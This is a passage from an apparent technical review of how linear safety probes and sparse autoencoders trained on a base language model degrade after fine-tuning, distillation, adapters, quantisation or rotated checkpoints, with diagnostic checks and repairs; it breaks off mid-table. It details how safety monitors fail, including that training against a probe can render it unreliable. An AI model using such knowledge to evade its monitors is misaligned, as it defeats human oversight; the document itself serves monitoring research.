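- If M adds half of the second coordinate to the first, the probe effectively reads (1, 0.5) and the scores become 2 and 1. The harmless letter now ranks above the harmful message, and no threshold can separate them correctly.

Researchers usually measure the ranking with the AUROC (AUC for short), which doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful inputs follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 2.09 apart, which gives an AUC of 0.93. A threshold that flags 5% of harmless inputs catches 67% of harmful ones. If fine-tuning raises every score by 1, the same threshold flags 26% of harmless inputs. If it lowers every score by 1, the threshold catches only 29% of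 harmful inputs. The AUC is 0.93 in all three cases, so a stable AUC doesn't show that the old threshold still works as intended.

### From an angle to a loss of accuracy

Let S be the distance between the two average scores, in standard deviations. If one draws a harmful and a harmless input at random, the difference between their scores has an average of S and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

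AUC = Φ(S/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose fine-tuning turns the direction between the two classes by an angle t away from the probe's direction and changes nothing else. If the classes are equal, round Gaussian clouds, their spread along the probe's direction stays the same, but the distance between their averages along that direction shrinks from S to S cos t. At 30 degrees, S falls from 2.09 to 1.81 and the AUC from 0.93 to about 0.90. The AUC would be 0.77 at 60 degrees and 0.5, or chance, at 90 degrees.

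Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the angle alone is a poor guide to how much the AUC will fall. If the same 30-degree rotation mixes the probe's direction with one along which inputs vary ten times as much, for reasons unrelated to harm, the AUC falls from 0.93 to 0.60. If inputs don't vary at all along the other direction, the AUC stays at 0.93, because the distance between the two classes' averages and the spread within each class shrink by the same factor.

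### Distilled and chat models

Tsatsos trained probes on four pretrained base models and applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from it and the chat model from the base model's developer.

The probes learned to separate safe from unsafe requests in XSTest, a set of 450 prompts designed so that alarming words alone don't identify the unsafe ones. For example, it pairs a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt and tested each probe on types of prompt it hadn't trained on. The table gives the angles between the base model's safety directions and the successor's. A safety direction is the average activation on unsafe prompts minus the average on safe ones.

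| Base model | AUC on base | Change on distilled model | Angle | Change on chat model | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The AUC hardly changed, even though distillation had moved the activations a long way. For activations of equal length, the cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 given earlier correspond to shifts of 28% to 65% of that length. These cosines come from a preliminary run that Tsatsos documented less fully.

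These results don't rule out a modest loss. The 95% interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B reaches −0.045, and Tsatsos notes that the true uncertainty is larger because the eight rounds of testing shared most of their training prompts. The averages also obscure differences between topics. With the layer fixed in advance, the probe's AUC on the distilled Llama model fell by 0.125 on prompts about historical events and by 0.062 on prompts about privacy.

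Comparing the successor with the base model also makes reuse look slightly better than it is, because the successors were easier to probe. In all eight cases, an auditor would have gained a small amount of AUC, between 0.006 and 0.033, by training a new probe on the successor instead of reusing the old one.

To see whether the safety direction had moved unusually far, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Most of these labels split the prompt types into two arbitrary halves, and others marked properties such as whether a prompt began with "How". Distillation turned the control directions by angles similar to the safety direction's. In three of the four model families, the safety direction turned slightly more than every direction built from an arbitrary split, and in the fourth it turned slightly less. Distillation therefore moved many directions at once. A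 change of coordinates could explain this, but so could widespread changes in what the models compute.

The round-cloud formula predicts that the reused probes should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation S available in the distilled models, but they kept 88% to 98%. This may be because the safety direction turned partly towards directions along which the prompts hardly vary, as in the earlier example. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from four averages with wide intervals, and the chat models showed no consistent gap between prediction and result.

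### The same probes on other prompts

Tsatsos also tested the probes on 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 harmless ones that sound harmful, all from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal. Reuse again caused little loss in AUC, with changes from −0.015 to +0.053, but the probes were much less accurate to begin with. Their AUCs on the base models ranged from 0.669 to 0.840, while a classifier that used only the characters in the prompt reached 0.640.

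The probes only narrowly beat a text classifier, so they may mostly be detecting the wording of a request. If so, they may transfer easily because the fine-tuned model still has to represent that wording. On XSTest, however, the probes beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20, so wording can't account for everything they detect there.

The default threshold produced too many false alarms. At a score of zero, which means safe and unsafe are equally likely, the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts on the base models and between 38% and 68% on the distilled models. The AUC changed by no more than 0.042 in either direction, so the probes still ranked prompts about as well as before, even though false alarms became more common. An upward offset in the scores would produce this pattern.

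A threshold can also fail when the model stays the same and only the text changes. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts on each base model, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. A developer who sees a monitor fail after an update should therefore check whether the users' requests have changed too.

### Adapters and quantisation

Duan first trained four kinds of probe on each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations (in synthetic prompts), and unsafe prompts in XSTest. Duan calls the XSTest probe a refusal-compliance monitor, although its labels mark whether a prompt is safe, not whether the model refused it.

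Each probe then read 12 updated versions of its model at six layers. Some updates only quantised the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. Others trained a LoRA adapter for general instructions, safety or the removal of personal information, and Duan tested each adapter both separately and merged into the weights. The last update was a safety adapter trained with QLoRA. With five probes for each combination, and without three quantised versions that were unavailable for Gemma, this gave 2,520 tests:

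| Update | Tests | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three families) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation is meant to preserve a model's outputs, and here it evidently preserved the probes' directions too. QLoRA degraded the probes most, even though storing the same models in 4 bits barely affected them by itself. The adapters that Duan tested both merged and unmerged gave nearly identical results, as expected, because merging an adapter changes only the order of the arithmetic.

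The 1,680 fine-tuning tests are not independent, because they all come from eight adapters, four for each model, and the five probes in each combination were trained on overlapping samples. In a separate check with three safety adapters trained from different random seeds, the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024, so the losses probably don't come from one unlucky training run.

The results depended heavily on what the probe was detecting:

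| Probe | Median AUC before update | Median change | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| XSTest | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates include quantisation, which accounts for a third of the tests in each row but only 16 of the 768 large drops. Among the fine-tuned models alone, the privacy probe's AUC must therefore have fallen by at least 0.05 in at least 82% of tests, compared with at most 12% for the XSTest probe.

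Part of this contrast arises because the AUC scale is compressed near 1. By the formula above, a probe that starts at an AUC of 0.993 must lose about 35% of its separation for its AUC to fall by 0.05, while one that starts at 0.848 must lose only 19%. But the privacy probe also loses more separation, about 31% based on its median figures, compared with about 8% for the XSTest probe.

Duan suggests two reasons why the privacy probe is fragile. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the models to remove personal information from text, so the way the models treat it may really have changed. The presence of a specific phone number or address may also be a small detail that occupies directions with little variance, where a small rotation could mix in a lot of unrelated variation, as in the example where the AUC fell to 0.60. Duan didn't measure those variances, so the second explanation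 remains a guess.

Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 of the combinations, and these probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. Most of the information separating the two classes was still linearly decodable after fine-tuning, but along a different direction.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies agree on the dataset they share. XSTest probes were stable for Tsatsos, and the XSTest probe was also the most stable of Duan's four. Their headline results conflict because Duan tested other properties too, and several other parts of the design also differ:

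| | Tsatsos | Duan |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pretrained model | Chat model |
| Update | Distillation or full chat training | Rank-16 adapters or quantisation |
| Property | Unsafe requests | Unsafe requests, personal information, high stakes |
| Prompt | Raw text | Chat format |
| Activation | Average over last eight tokens | Last token only |
| Layer | Chosen for accuracy on the base model | Six fixed layers |

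Other studies also find that some properties transfer better than others. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied truthfulness probes from the Llama 3.1 8B base model to two models fine-tuned from it. On six sets of true and false statements, the accuracy of these probes was within four percentage points of the accuracy of probes built on the fine-tuned models. Accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the ranking, so fine-tuning probably didn't add a large offset to the probe scores.

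The refusal direction, which Du and colleagues computed from average activations on harmful and harmless requests, did not transfer well from the base model to the chat model. Removing the chat model's own direction from its activations cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. But the base model refused only 21% of these requests, so its direction may largely represent harmful subject matter instead of refusal. In that case, the mismatch wouldn't show that the coordinates had changed.

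Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied probes that predict a number instead of a class. They asked base models from the Gemma 2 and Yi families questions that chat models tend to refuse, such as the average IQ in a country. They trained probes to predict the answers from activations on a neutral sentence that only named the country. They then applied the probes to the chat models' activations and compared the predictions with the answers those models gave when jailbroken.

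Many of the probes worked about as well as ones trained on the chat models, but others did much worse, especially those for politicians and invented names. Shrivastava and Holtzman measured success by Pearson correlation, which ignores an offset or a positive rescaling, so we can't tell from their results whether the predicted numbers were still correct. A low correlation could mean that the information moved in the chat model or that the chat model gives different answers from the base model.

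The broad kind of property being probed can't fully explain why Tsatsos and Duan disagree. Both tested probes for harmful requests, and Duan's lost at least 0.05 AUC in over a third of the tests on datasets other than XSTest.

A model begins its answer right after the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, and fine-tuning directly trains what it does at that token. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides evidence that this matters. Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and trained probes on both the tokens of the text and the last token of the prompt.

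On the text, a probe trained on one version and used on the other had a separation S at most 0.15 lower, on average, than a probe trained on the version it was used on. At the last token, the average loss in the upper third of the network was 0.7 to 1.9. For a probe with an AUC of 0.93, a loss of 0.15 would reduce the AUC to about 0.91. A loss of 0.7 would reduce it to 0.84, and a loss of 1.9 would reduce it to 0.55.

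The contrast is large, but many of the probes on the text were at the maximum measurable accuracy, where a small loss wouldn't be visible. Laubrock regards only the short chat messages as a demanding test of those positions, and the largest loss for any model on those messages was 0.16. The prompts also ended with a question about the property that the probes detected, so the last token of an ordinary user request may change less.

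Duan also found a small piece of evidence for this. In 12 of the combinations, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 AUC, compared with 0.030 for those that read the prompt. Tsatsos didn't test the last token alone, and averaging over eight tokens could also help by cancelling changes specific to one token.

Tsatsos chose layers where the base model separated the classes well, while Duan's figures include all six layers. This difference probably doesn't explain much, because when Tsatsos repeated the transfer at every layer with a simpler reader, which projects activations onto the safety direction, the largest loss was only 0.030.

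The amount of training doesn't explain the disagreement in any simple way, because distillation on hundreds of thousands of long answers degraded the probes less than a rank-16 adapter did. The training objective may matter more. Training an adapter to remove personal information directly rewards changes in how the model handles that information, while distillation on reasoning doesn't obviously reward changes in how the model represents harmful requests.

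A probe trained before reinforcement learning may or may not remain accurate afterward. In Tsatsos's preliminary run, the AUC changed by at most 0.002. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through reinforcement learning on code. The prompts assigned tasks to several names, and the probe had to identify the task for one of them. The original probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The remaining loss could mean that the information became weaker or was no longer encoded linearly. This was a single training run, but it shows that reinforcement learning can make a probe outdated, even though it often changes few weights.

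None of these updates used the probe as a training signal. Training that penalises a fixed probe's score can make that probe unreliable, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports.

No study has yet varied the starting model, prompt format, position and type of update separately with the same probes. A useful first step would be to train Duan's privacy probe on the models that Tsatsos used, with and without the chat format, and read it at the last token and averaged over the final eight tokens. Position would be the likely cause if the probe failed only at the last token, whereas the property being probed would matter more if it failed everywhere.

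### Repairing a probe without labels

A developer who has kept the original labelled prompts can run them through the updated model and fit a new probe, which takes little computing. For cases where no labels are available, Duan tested the realignment map introduced earlier, here a matrix A fitted on unlabelled pairs so that Ah′ is close to h. The old probe's score is then

w·(Ah′) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + b

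The right-hand side shows that the repaired probe is still a linear probe on the fine-tuned model, with new weights Aᵀw. The developer can compute these weights once and then discard A, so the repair doesn't slow the monitor down.

Duan tested realignment in 216 combinations of model, update, layer and probe. In 105, the probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair. Realignment repaired all of the other 111 without new labels: 51 privacy probes, 27 harmfulness probes, 24 high-stakes probes and 9 XSTest probes.

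A probe counted as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUC or ended above 0.70. This was a lenient standard, since a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would pass at 0.90. Typical results were much better. Realignment brought the privacy probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The harmfulness probes returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, slightly above their original 0.951.

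Two controls show that the repair depended on a real correspondence between the models. Replacing A with a random rotation made the probes worse, and so did fitting A on shuffled pairs, which matched each activation of the updated model with the base model's activation on a different prompt. However, the 111 successes are not independent, because all the probes for a given model, update and layer shared one map. Duan also doesn't specify the map's form, so it is unclear how expressive it had to be.

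Duan judged success by AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so the result doesn't establish that the old alarm threshold worked again. A map with a constant term could remove the offset w·c, but a purely linear map generally couldn't. Even after a successful realignment, a developer should therefore check how often the probe raises an alarm on harmless requests.

If only the threshold has failed, the direction doesn't need to change. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes two ways to set a new threshold. One is to keep a set of harmless prompts, score them again after the update, and choose the threshold that gives the intended false alarm rate. In the earlier example, where every score rose by 1 and false alarms went from 5% to 26%, this would raise the threshold by 1 and restore the original behaviour exactly.

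The other method uses unlabelled traffic, so nobody has to know which requests are harmless. If the old threshold was higher than 98% of the scores before the update, the new one is set higher than 98% of the scores after it. This keeps the share of requests that raise an alarm the same. If harmful requests become more common at the same time as the update, the new threshold will be too high and the probe will miss some of them.

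## When the comparison fails and how to detect it

A probe can stop working, or the activation difference can be as large as the activations themselves, even when fine-tuning changed the model little. The cause may be how the checkpoint was stored, which library loaded it, or that the two models tokenize the prompt differently.

Comparing the base model with itself catches many of these problems and takes little compute. The base model goes through both halves of the comparison, the second time with the loader, tokenizer and chat template meant for the fine-tuned model. The two sets of activations should agree apart from rounding, and any larger difference comes from the procedure. This test can't detect a problem in the fine-tuned checkpoint itself, such as a rotation that its publisher applied before release.

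### Rotated checkpoints

Engineers rotate models because large outliers make quantisation inaccurate. A symmetric 4-bit format has about seven levels on each side of zero. If those levels must cover a coordinate of 200, they are about 29 apart, and every ordinary entry of size 1 rounds to zero.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) removes the outliers by rotating the residual stream with a randomised Hadamard matrix. Every entry of this matrix is 1 or −1, up to a common scaling factor, so the rotation spreads each coordinate evenly over all the new ones. At width 4,096, a coordinate of 200 contributes only 3.1 or −3.1 to each new coordinate. The method first absorbs the RMSNorm gains, as SliceGPT does, and the full-precision outputs don't change.

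*SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tried 100 random rotations on Llama 2 7B with 4-bit weights and activations, and the best beat the worst by 13 percentage points in average accuracy. The method therefore trains the rotation to minimise the quantised model's loss. *DFRot* (2024) lists OSTQuant as another method that trains its rotations. Two quantised releases of the same model can thus have different coordinates, in which case the conversion for one won't work on the other.

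A rotated model's behaviour gives little warning. QuaRot's 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B kept 99% of the original's accuracy on zero-shot tasks. The activations and the stored weights are more informative:

- **Kurtosis.** In Llama 2 7B, Liu and colleagues measured the inputs that blocks read from the stream. Kurtosis exceeded 200 in many layers before rotation and was about 3 in all of them afterwards. A fine-tuned model with a kurtosis near 3 and a base model with heavy tails have probably not been stored in the same coordinates. This check would miss a model whose coordinates someone had merely reordered.
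- **Gains.** If every RMSNorm gain in the file equals 1, someone has probably absorbed the original gains into other weights, which is a preparation for rotating.
- **Embeddings.** If two models' starting vectors differ greatly while the dot products between tokens match, one model is a rotated copy of the other or of a close relative.

The embeddings can also be used to undo the rotation. If the columns of E are the base model's embeddings and those of E′ are the rotated model's, then E′ = QE, and fitting a rotation to the two matrices recovers Q without running either model. Multiplying the rotated model's activations by Qᵀ then returns them to the base model's coordinates. This works if fine-tuning left the embeddings nearly unchanged apart from the rotation. Using the original unrotated checkpoint is simpler when it is available.

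If someone rotates both models with the same Q, the activation difference becomes Q(h′ − h). Subtraction still works and the difference has the correct length, but a probe or SAE trained on the unrotated base model will fail on both rotated models.

### What loading software changes

Interpretability libraries often rewrite a model's weights as they load it, to make the arithmetic easier to analyse. In TransformerLens, the older loader, HookedTransformer, folds LayerNorm into other weights and centres weights by default, while the newer TransformerBridge keeps the original weights unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. A researcher who loads the base model with one and the fine-tuned model with the other may therefore compare two different versions of the residual stream.

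Folding moves the normaliser's gains and offset into the next matrix. With a diagonal matrix D of gains, an offset o, and a next layer with weights W and bias b, the calculation is

W(D Norm(h) + o) + b = (WD) Norm(h) + (b + Wo)

The TransformerLens page *further comments* gives this identity in the library's notation. The stream h is the same on both sides of the identity, so folding doesn't affect differences between stream activations. Folding does change the normalised vector that the next layer reads, and some researchers save that vector instead of the stream.

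Centring the matrices that write to the residual stream removes the average from everything they write. Suppose an activation is (3, 4, 8) in a model loaded without centring. Its average is 5, so the centred version is (−2, −1, 3). LayerNorm would subtract the average anyway, so the model's outputs don't change, but the two vectors differ by (5, 5, 5) and their cosine is only 0.40. In a centred model, the entries of every activation add up to zero, apart from rounding. If this is true of only one of the two models, subtracting each activation's average from its entries in both models fixes the comparison.

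This is how common loading and quantisation steps affect the stored stream:

| Operation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|
| Rotating the matrices that write to and read from the stream | Rotates it at every layer and position |
| Rotating values, keys and queries inside attention heads | None |
| Rotating activations inside the feed-forward block | None |
| Folding gains and offsets into the next matrix | None, but the normalised copy changes |
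| Centring the matrices that read from the stream | None |
| Centring the matrices that write to the stream | Removes the average of its entries |

The two rows on centring apply only to LayerNorm models, because centring the weights would change what an RMSNorm model computes. For RMSNorm models, the TransformerLens documentation page *transformer lens.HookedTransformer* tells users to disable the centring that follows folding.

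Folding the final normaliser's gains into the unembedding can still break a lens that applies the normaliser itself. The Tuned Lens tutorial loads GPT-2 without folding for this reason. If the library has folded the gains and the lens applies them again, a coordinate with a gain of 1.5 is multiplied by 2.25. A quick check is to apply the logit lens to the last layer, where it should reproduce the model's own predictions.

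### Positions that don't match

The two models' tokenizers can split the same text differently. Suppose a developer adds a special token that marks the start of a model's reasoning. The fine-tuned model's tokenizer turns the marker into one token, while the base model's splits it into five ordinary tokens. A later word at position 40 in the fine-tuned model is then at position 44 in the base model, so subtracting activations at the same position number compares unrelated words from the marker onwards. The models' similarity would be normal before the marker and drop abruptly there.

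Researchers can detect this misalignment by comparing the two lists of token IDs before running the models. Shifting the positions by four would line the words up again, but the models would still have processed different tokens before them, so it is better to remove the marker from both prompts. If the tokenizers differ throughout, researchers can compare activations only where both tokenizers end a token at the same character. The measured differences will then include the effect of how each tokenizer split the earlier text.

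Even when the token IDs match, the base model's embedding for a chat marker may contain little useful information. Tokenizers often reserve IDs for later use, so the base model's embedding matrix may include a row for a marker that never occurred in its training text. The activation difference at the marker then compares what the fine-tuned model learned about it with the base model's response to an essentially arbitrary vector. This can also affect later positions, since they attend to the marker.

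An unusually short embedding can be a sign that a marker's row is untrained, though an untrained row can also have an ordinary length. A more direct test is to replace the markers with plain words such as "User" and "Assistant" in both models' prompts. If the difference between the models at the user's message changes a lot, the unfamiliar markers caused much of it.

Excluding template positions from an audit would be a mistake, because fine-tuning often changes the model most there. Verbalizers recovered secret words most reliably from positions before the user's message, and Gemma's template tokens accounted for much of the difference between its base and chat versions. Auditors can report these positions separately and repeat the comparison on raw text. If the same change appears with and without the template, the base model's unfamiliarity with the template markers can't fully explain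 it.

Padding also causes mistakes. To process prompts of different lengths together, software fills the shorter ones with dummy tokens. If a 20-token prompt is padded to 100 tokens, an average over all its positions consists mostly of dummies, and the last position may be one of them. Padding on the left also changes the index of every real token. Running a prompt alone and then in a padded batch should give the same activations at its real tokens, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, the software is probably handling the padding incorrectly.

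### A few very long activations

Many models produce activations with far larger norms than usual at the first token and at delimiters such as newlines. Sun and colleagues (2024) called these massive activations. They are the outliers that made the base model's SAE look so much worse on Mistral-7B-Instruct.

A few very long activations can dominate averages and least-squares fits. Take 499 ordinary activations of length 1 and one of length 50. The long one contributes 2,500 of the total squared length, or 83%. Suppose the two models agree perfectly on it but have unrelated activations everywhere else. The identity map would still have an R² of about 0.67, compared with −1 on the ordinary activations alone.

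Averaging differences can instead make a small change look large. If every activation moves by 1% of its length in a random direction, the 499 ordinary changes mostly cancel and sum to a vector of length about 0.22. The single long activation contributes 0.5, so it determines most of the result.

Adding more texts doesn't necessarily improve a realignment map. When every text begins with the same start token, the causal mask makes each model's activation at that position identical across texts. Ten thousand texts then supply ten thousand copies of one pair of vectors, and the map will fit that pair very closely and the other pairs less well.

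Plotting activation lengths by position shows whether a few activations are much longer than the rest, and repeating the analysis without them shows whether they determine the result. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai et al., 2026) leaves start, end and padding tokens out of every SAE evaluation, following a standard benchmark. Alternatively, rescaling all activations to the same length keeps these positions in the analysis and resembles what the model's own normaliser does before each block. Rotating the stream doesn't help, because rotation doesn't change an activation's length.

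Researchers should still look at the long activations separately, since the Activation Difference Lens found readable traces of fine-tuning within the first five positions.

### When training goes too far

The problems described so far come from the files or the procedure. Training itself can also change a model so much that the base model's readers stop working, and the number of training tokens poorly predicts when this happens.

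Gupte and colleagues repeatedly trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B on their own output. In each of five generations, the current model wrote about 5.1 million tokens and then trained on them. The researchers gave a control model the same amount of training on fresh human-written text. They applied existing SAEs, trained on the original models, to every generation without changing them.

The SAEs reconstructed the self-trained models' activations progressively worse than the controls'. In Gemma, the gap was small at layer 5, moderate at layer 12 and large at layer 19. In Pythia, the gap grew for all three types of SAE, and the largest dictionary was affected most. By the fifth generation, the self-trained models were also worse at predicting human-written text, with a perplexity 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

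The five generations used only about 26 million tokens in total. Chat models and code models often train on far more text while keeping much of the base model's structure, so the content of the training data evidently matters a lot. But the published gaps are relative to the controls, so a gap near zero doesn't show that the old SAE still works, because it might have deteriorated equally on both models. Gupte and colleagues also trained each sequence of models only once.

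They explain the damage with a simplified linear dictionary that keeps the k directions in which activations vary most. Let P₀ project onto the directions from the original model and P onto the best ones for the current model, and let Σ be the current covariance matrix. The extra error from keeping the old dictionary is

tr[(P − P₀)Σ]

Suppose activations have a variance of 9 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the dictionary keeps only the first axis. It leaves 1 of the total variance of 10 unexplained. If training turns both axes by 30 degrees, the old direction captures only 7, so the unexplained variance rises from 1 to 3. If training had only increased the variances, the best direction would have stayed the same and the extra error would be zero. (A real SAE could still change, since larger activations would push more features over their thresholds.)

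Continuing to train the old SAE on each new model closed most of the reconstruction gap, but in Pythia it didn't fully restore the usefulness of individual features. Linear probes on all the features worked about as well as on the control, while probes limited to the one, two or five most relevant features still did worse. The information was still there but spread across more features. Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind after the extra SAE training.

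Good reconstruction doesn't rule this out. A pair of directions rotated 45 degrees from the original pair spans the same plane and can rebuild the same activations. But a concept that had a coefficient of 1 on one original direction has coefficients of about 0.71 on both new directions, up to sign. A researcher who reads one feature at a time would find the concept harder to see.

A more extreme failure occurred in an image model. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder to classify photographs and applied an SAE trained on the original encoder:

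| Model | CKA with original | Variance the SAE left unexplained | Features still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 22% | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 128% | 19% |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 65% | 43% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on drift | 1.00 | 23% | 67% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the SAE's reconstruction was worse than always predicting the average. A change of coordinates can't fully explain this, because a rotated copy would have a CKA of 1. The experiment compares only the encoder's final output, which feeds a classifier that trains along with it. In a language model's middle layers, many later blocks still depend on the old directions, so we can infer little from these figures about how far a residual stream would drift.

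The penalty is λ‖h′ − h‖², here applied to that final output. Unlike a KL penalty on predictions, it also penalises a rotation. It didn't reduce accuracy on ImageNet, the set of photographs used for fine-tuning, which was 82.8% with the penalty and 81.3% without it. Much of the drift was therefore unnecessary for learning the task. Even so, a third of the original features were no longer in use, so a nearly perfect CKA and good reconstruction didn't mean that the encoder used the same features for each image.

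### What a realignment map has to change

Dingeto directly estimates how complicated the repair has to be, but for very small models with 8 layers and a width of 256. The models were trained on 120,000 short stories made by filling in the blanks of a template. The readers predict details such as a character's name from the activations at layer 4.

After 1,500 further training steps, the original readers' accuracy was close to chance in all three models tested. The readers also failed on models trained from different random seeds, in all six pairs. Dingeto restored the reader's accuracy in each of these nine cases with an affine map fitted to about 7,000 unlabeled pairs of activations.

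Dingeto then restricted the map to see which part of it mattered:

- Maps of rank 1 or 4 recovered almost nothing.
- A pure rotation recovered about half of the lost accuracy.
- Changes of rank 16 to 64 that didn't have to preserve lengths and angles recovered nearly all of it.

The rotation didn't recover everything, so besides rotating the stream, training must have stretched some directions relative to others or mixed them in ways that a rotation can't undo. This is limited evidence against relying on rotations alone, because the breakdown covers only three cases. Two compare models with different seeds, and one compares a model with a later version of itself.

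The rank probably doesn't carry over to large models. Ranks of 16 to 64 are 6% to 25% of a width of 256, and the same proportions of 4,096 would be 256 to 1,024. The experiment doesn't show whether the proportion or the absolute number would stay the same. The template has only a handful of blanks, so a few dozen directions may be enough to represent everything the readers look for in it, but ordinary text contains far more to represent.

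The speed of the failure is probably also specific to this setting. These models were trained from scratch on one kind of story, and continued training could still change much of what they had learned. Fine-tuning a large pretrained model usually changes its weights by a smaller proportion. Duan's successful repairs on models with 2 and 7 billion parameters suggest that affine maps help at a realistic size, but they don't show which part of the map is responsible for the improvement.

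A larger model also needs more pairs. For each output coordinate, an affine map has one unknown per input coordinate plus a constant, which makes 257 unknowns at width 256. The 7,000 pairs are about 27 times that number. Keeping the same ratio at width 4,096 would take about 112,000 pairs, unless the researcher restricts the map to fewer dimensions or penalises large entries.

### Different widths, depths and origins

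A model's name is unreliable evidence of its origin. Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared earlier, have similar names but come from separate pretraining runs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has DeepSeek's name but started from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Comparing the weights is more reliable and doesn't require running either model. With each matrix flattened into a vector, the cosine between two independently trained 4,096 by 4,096 matrices should be about 0.0002 in size, while the cosine between a matrix and its fine-tuned version should be close to 1 after ordinary fine-tuning. Normalisation gains are unsuitable for this test because they are often all positive and similar in size, which gives a high cosine even for unrelated models. A rotated copy of the base model also gives a low cosine, so a low result is a reason to compare the dot products between token embeddings.

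If the models are unrelated, the best solution is to find the fine-tuned model's real starting point. If researchers can't find it, they can fit an affine map, as they do between model families, though some information may not transfer.

Adding or removing layers can break the comparison even when the remaining weights are identical. Suppose a developer removes layers 10 to 12 from a 32-layer model. The original layer 13 becomes layer 10, so from there on, matching layers by number pairs the wrong ones. Using the original numbers fixes the pairing, but every layer after the gap still receives an input that lacks what the removed layers would have added. If the developer hasn't documented the change, measuring each layer's similarity to several layers of the other model can reveal the shift.

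If the two models have different widths, subtracting their residual streams requires an affine map first. If the new model is narrower, the map can't recover anything that model no longer has room to represent.

### Moved information and lost information

When an old reader fails and the procedure is sound, the information it used may have moved to a different direction or disappeared from that part of the stream. Training a new reader on the fine-tuned model helps distinguish the two. If the new reader succeeds, the information is still there. If it also fails, the information is at least no longer in a form this kind of reader can use.

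In Dingeto's models that trained for 1,500 further steps, the information had moved, since the realignment map made the old readers work again. In another experiment, Dingeto trained a model to make its activations resemble a verbalizer's reconstructions of them. Even newly trained probes then lost accuracy, although the model's perplexity didn't change. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that a particular layer and position still contain the information an auditor wants.

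Information can also fade quickly when nothing in training rewards keeping it accessible. Dingeto added linear heads to Pythia-160M during training, which rewarded the model for keeping certain words readable from its middle layer. One task was to identify which of 64 common words had appeared eight tokens earlier. Training then continued without the heads, and Dingeto fitted a new probe at each checkpoint:

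| Further training steps | Accuracy after training with heads | Accuracy after training without heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 11.5% |
| 250 | 32.0% | 15.1% |
| 1,000 | 18.0% | 11.8% |
| 2,000 | 16.9% | 13.6% |

Because each probe was new, the fall in accuracy can't come from an outdated direction. Turning the heads on for every tenth step kept accuracy at 89.1% after 2,000 steps. Each version of this experiment used a single training run, and the heads had made the information unusually easy to read.

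Information described here as "lost" may still be present in the model. A linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear one would find. The word from eight tokens earlier may also still be readable at its own position, where later layers can reach it through attention. Before concluding that fine-tuning removed information, a researcher should try neighbouring layers and other positions.

A new probe that scores well can also mislead, because it may rely on a different cue from the old one. For example, the old probe may have detected harmful requests from their subject matter, while the fine-tuned model now also represents its decision to refuse. A new probe could detect the refusal decision and score just as well even if the original representation were gone. It would then miss harmful requests that the model does not refuse, which are the most important ones for a monitor to catch.

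Testing the old probe after applying a realignment map helps here because the map is fitted without labels, so it can't pick up a convenient cue for the task. If the old probe works again, the information it used has probably moved. If only the new probe works, the researcher should check whether both probes make the same mistakes.

### Causes, checks and repairs

| Cause | Symptom | Check | Repair |
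|---|---|---|---|
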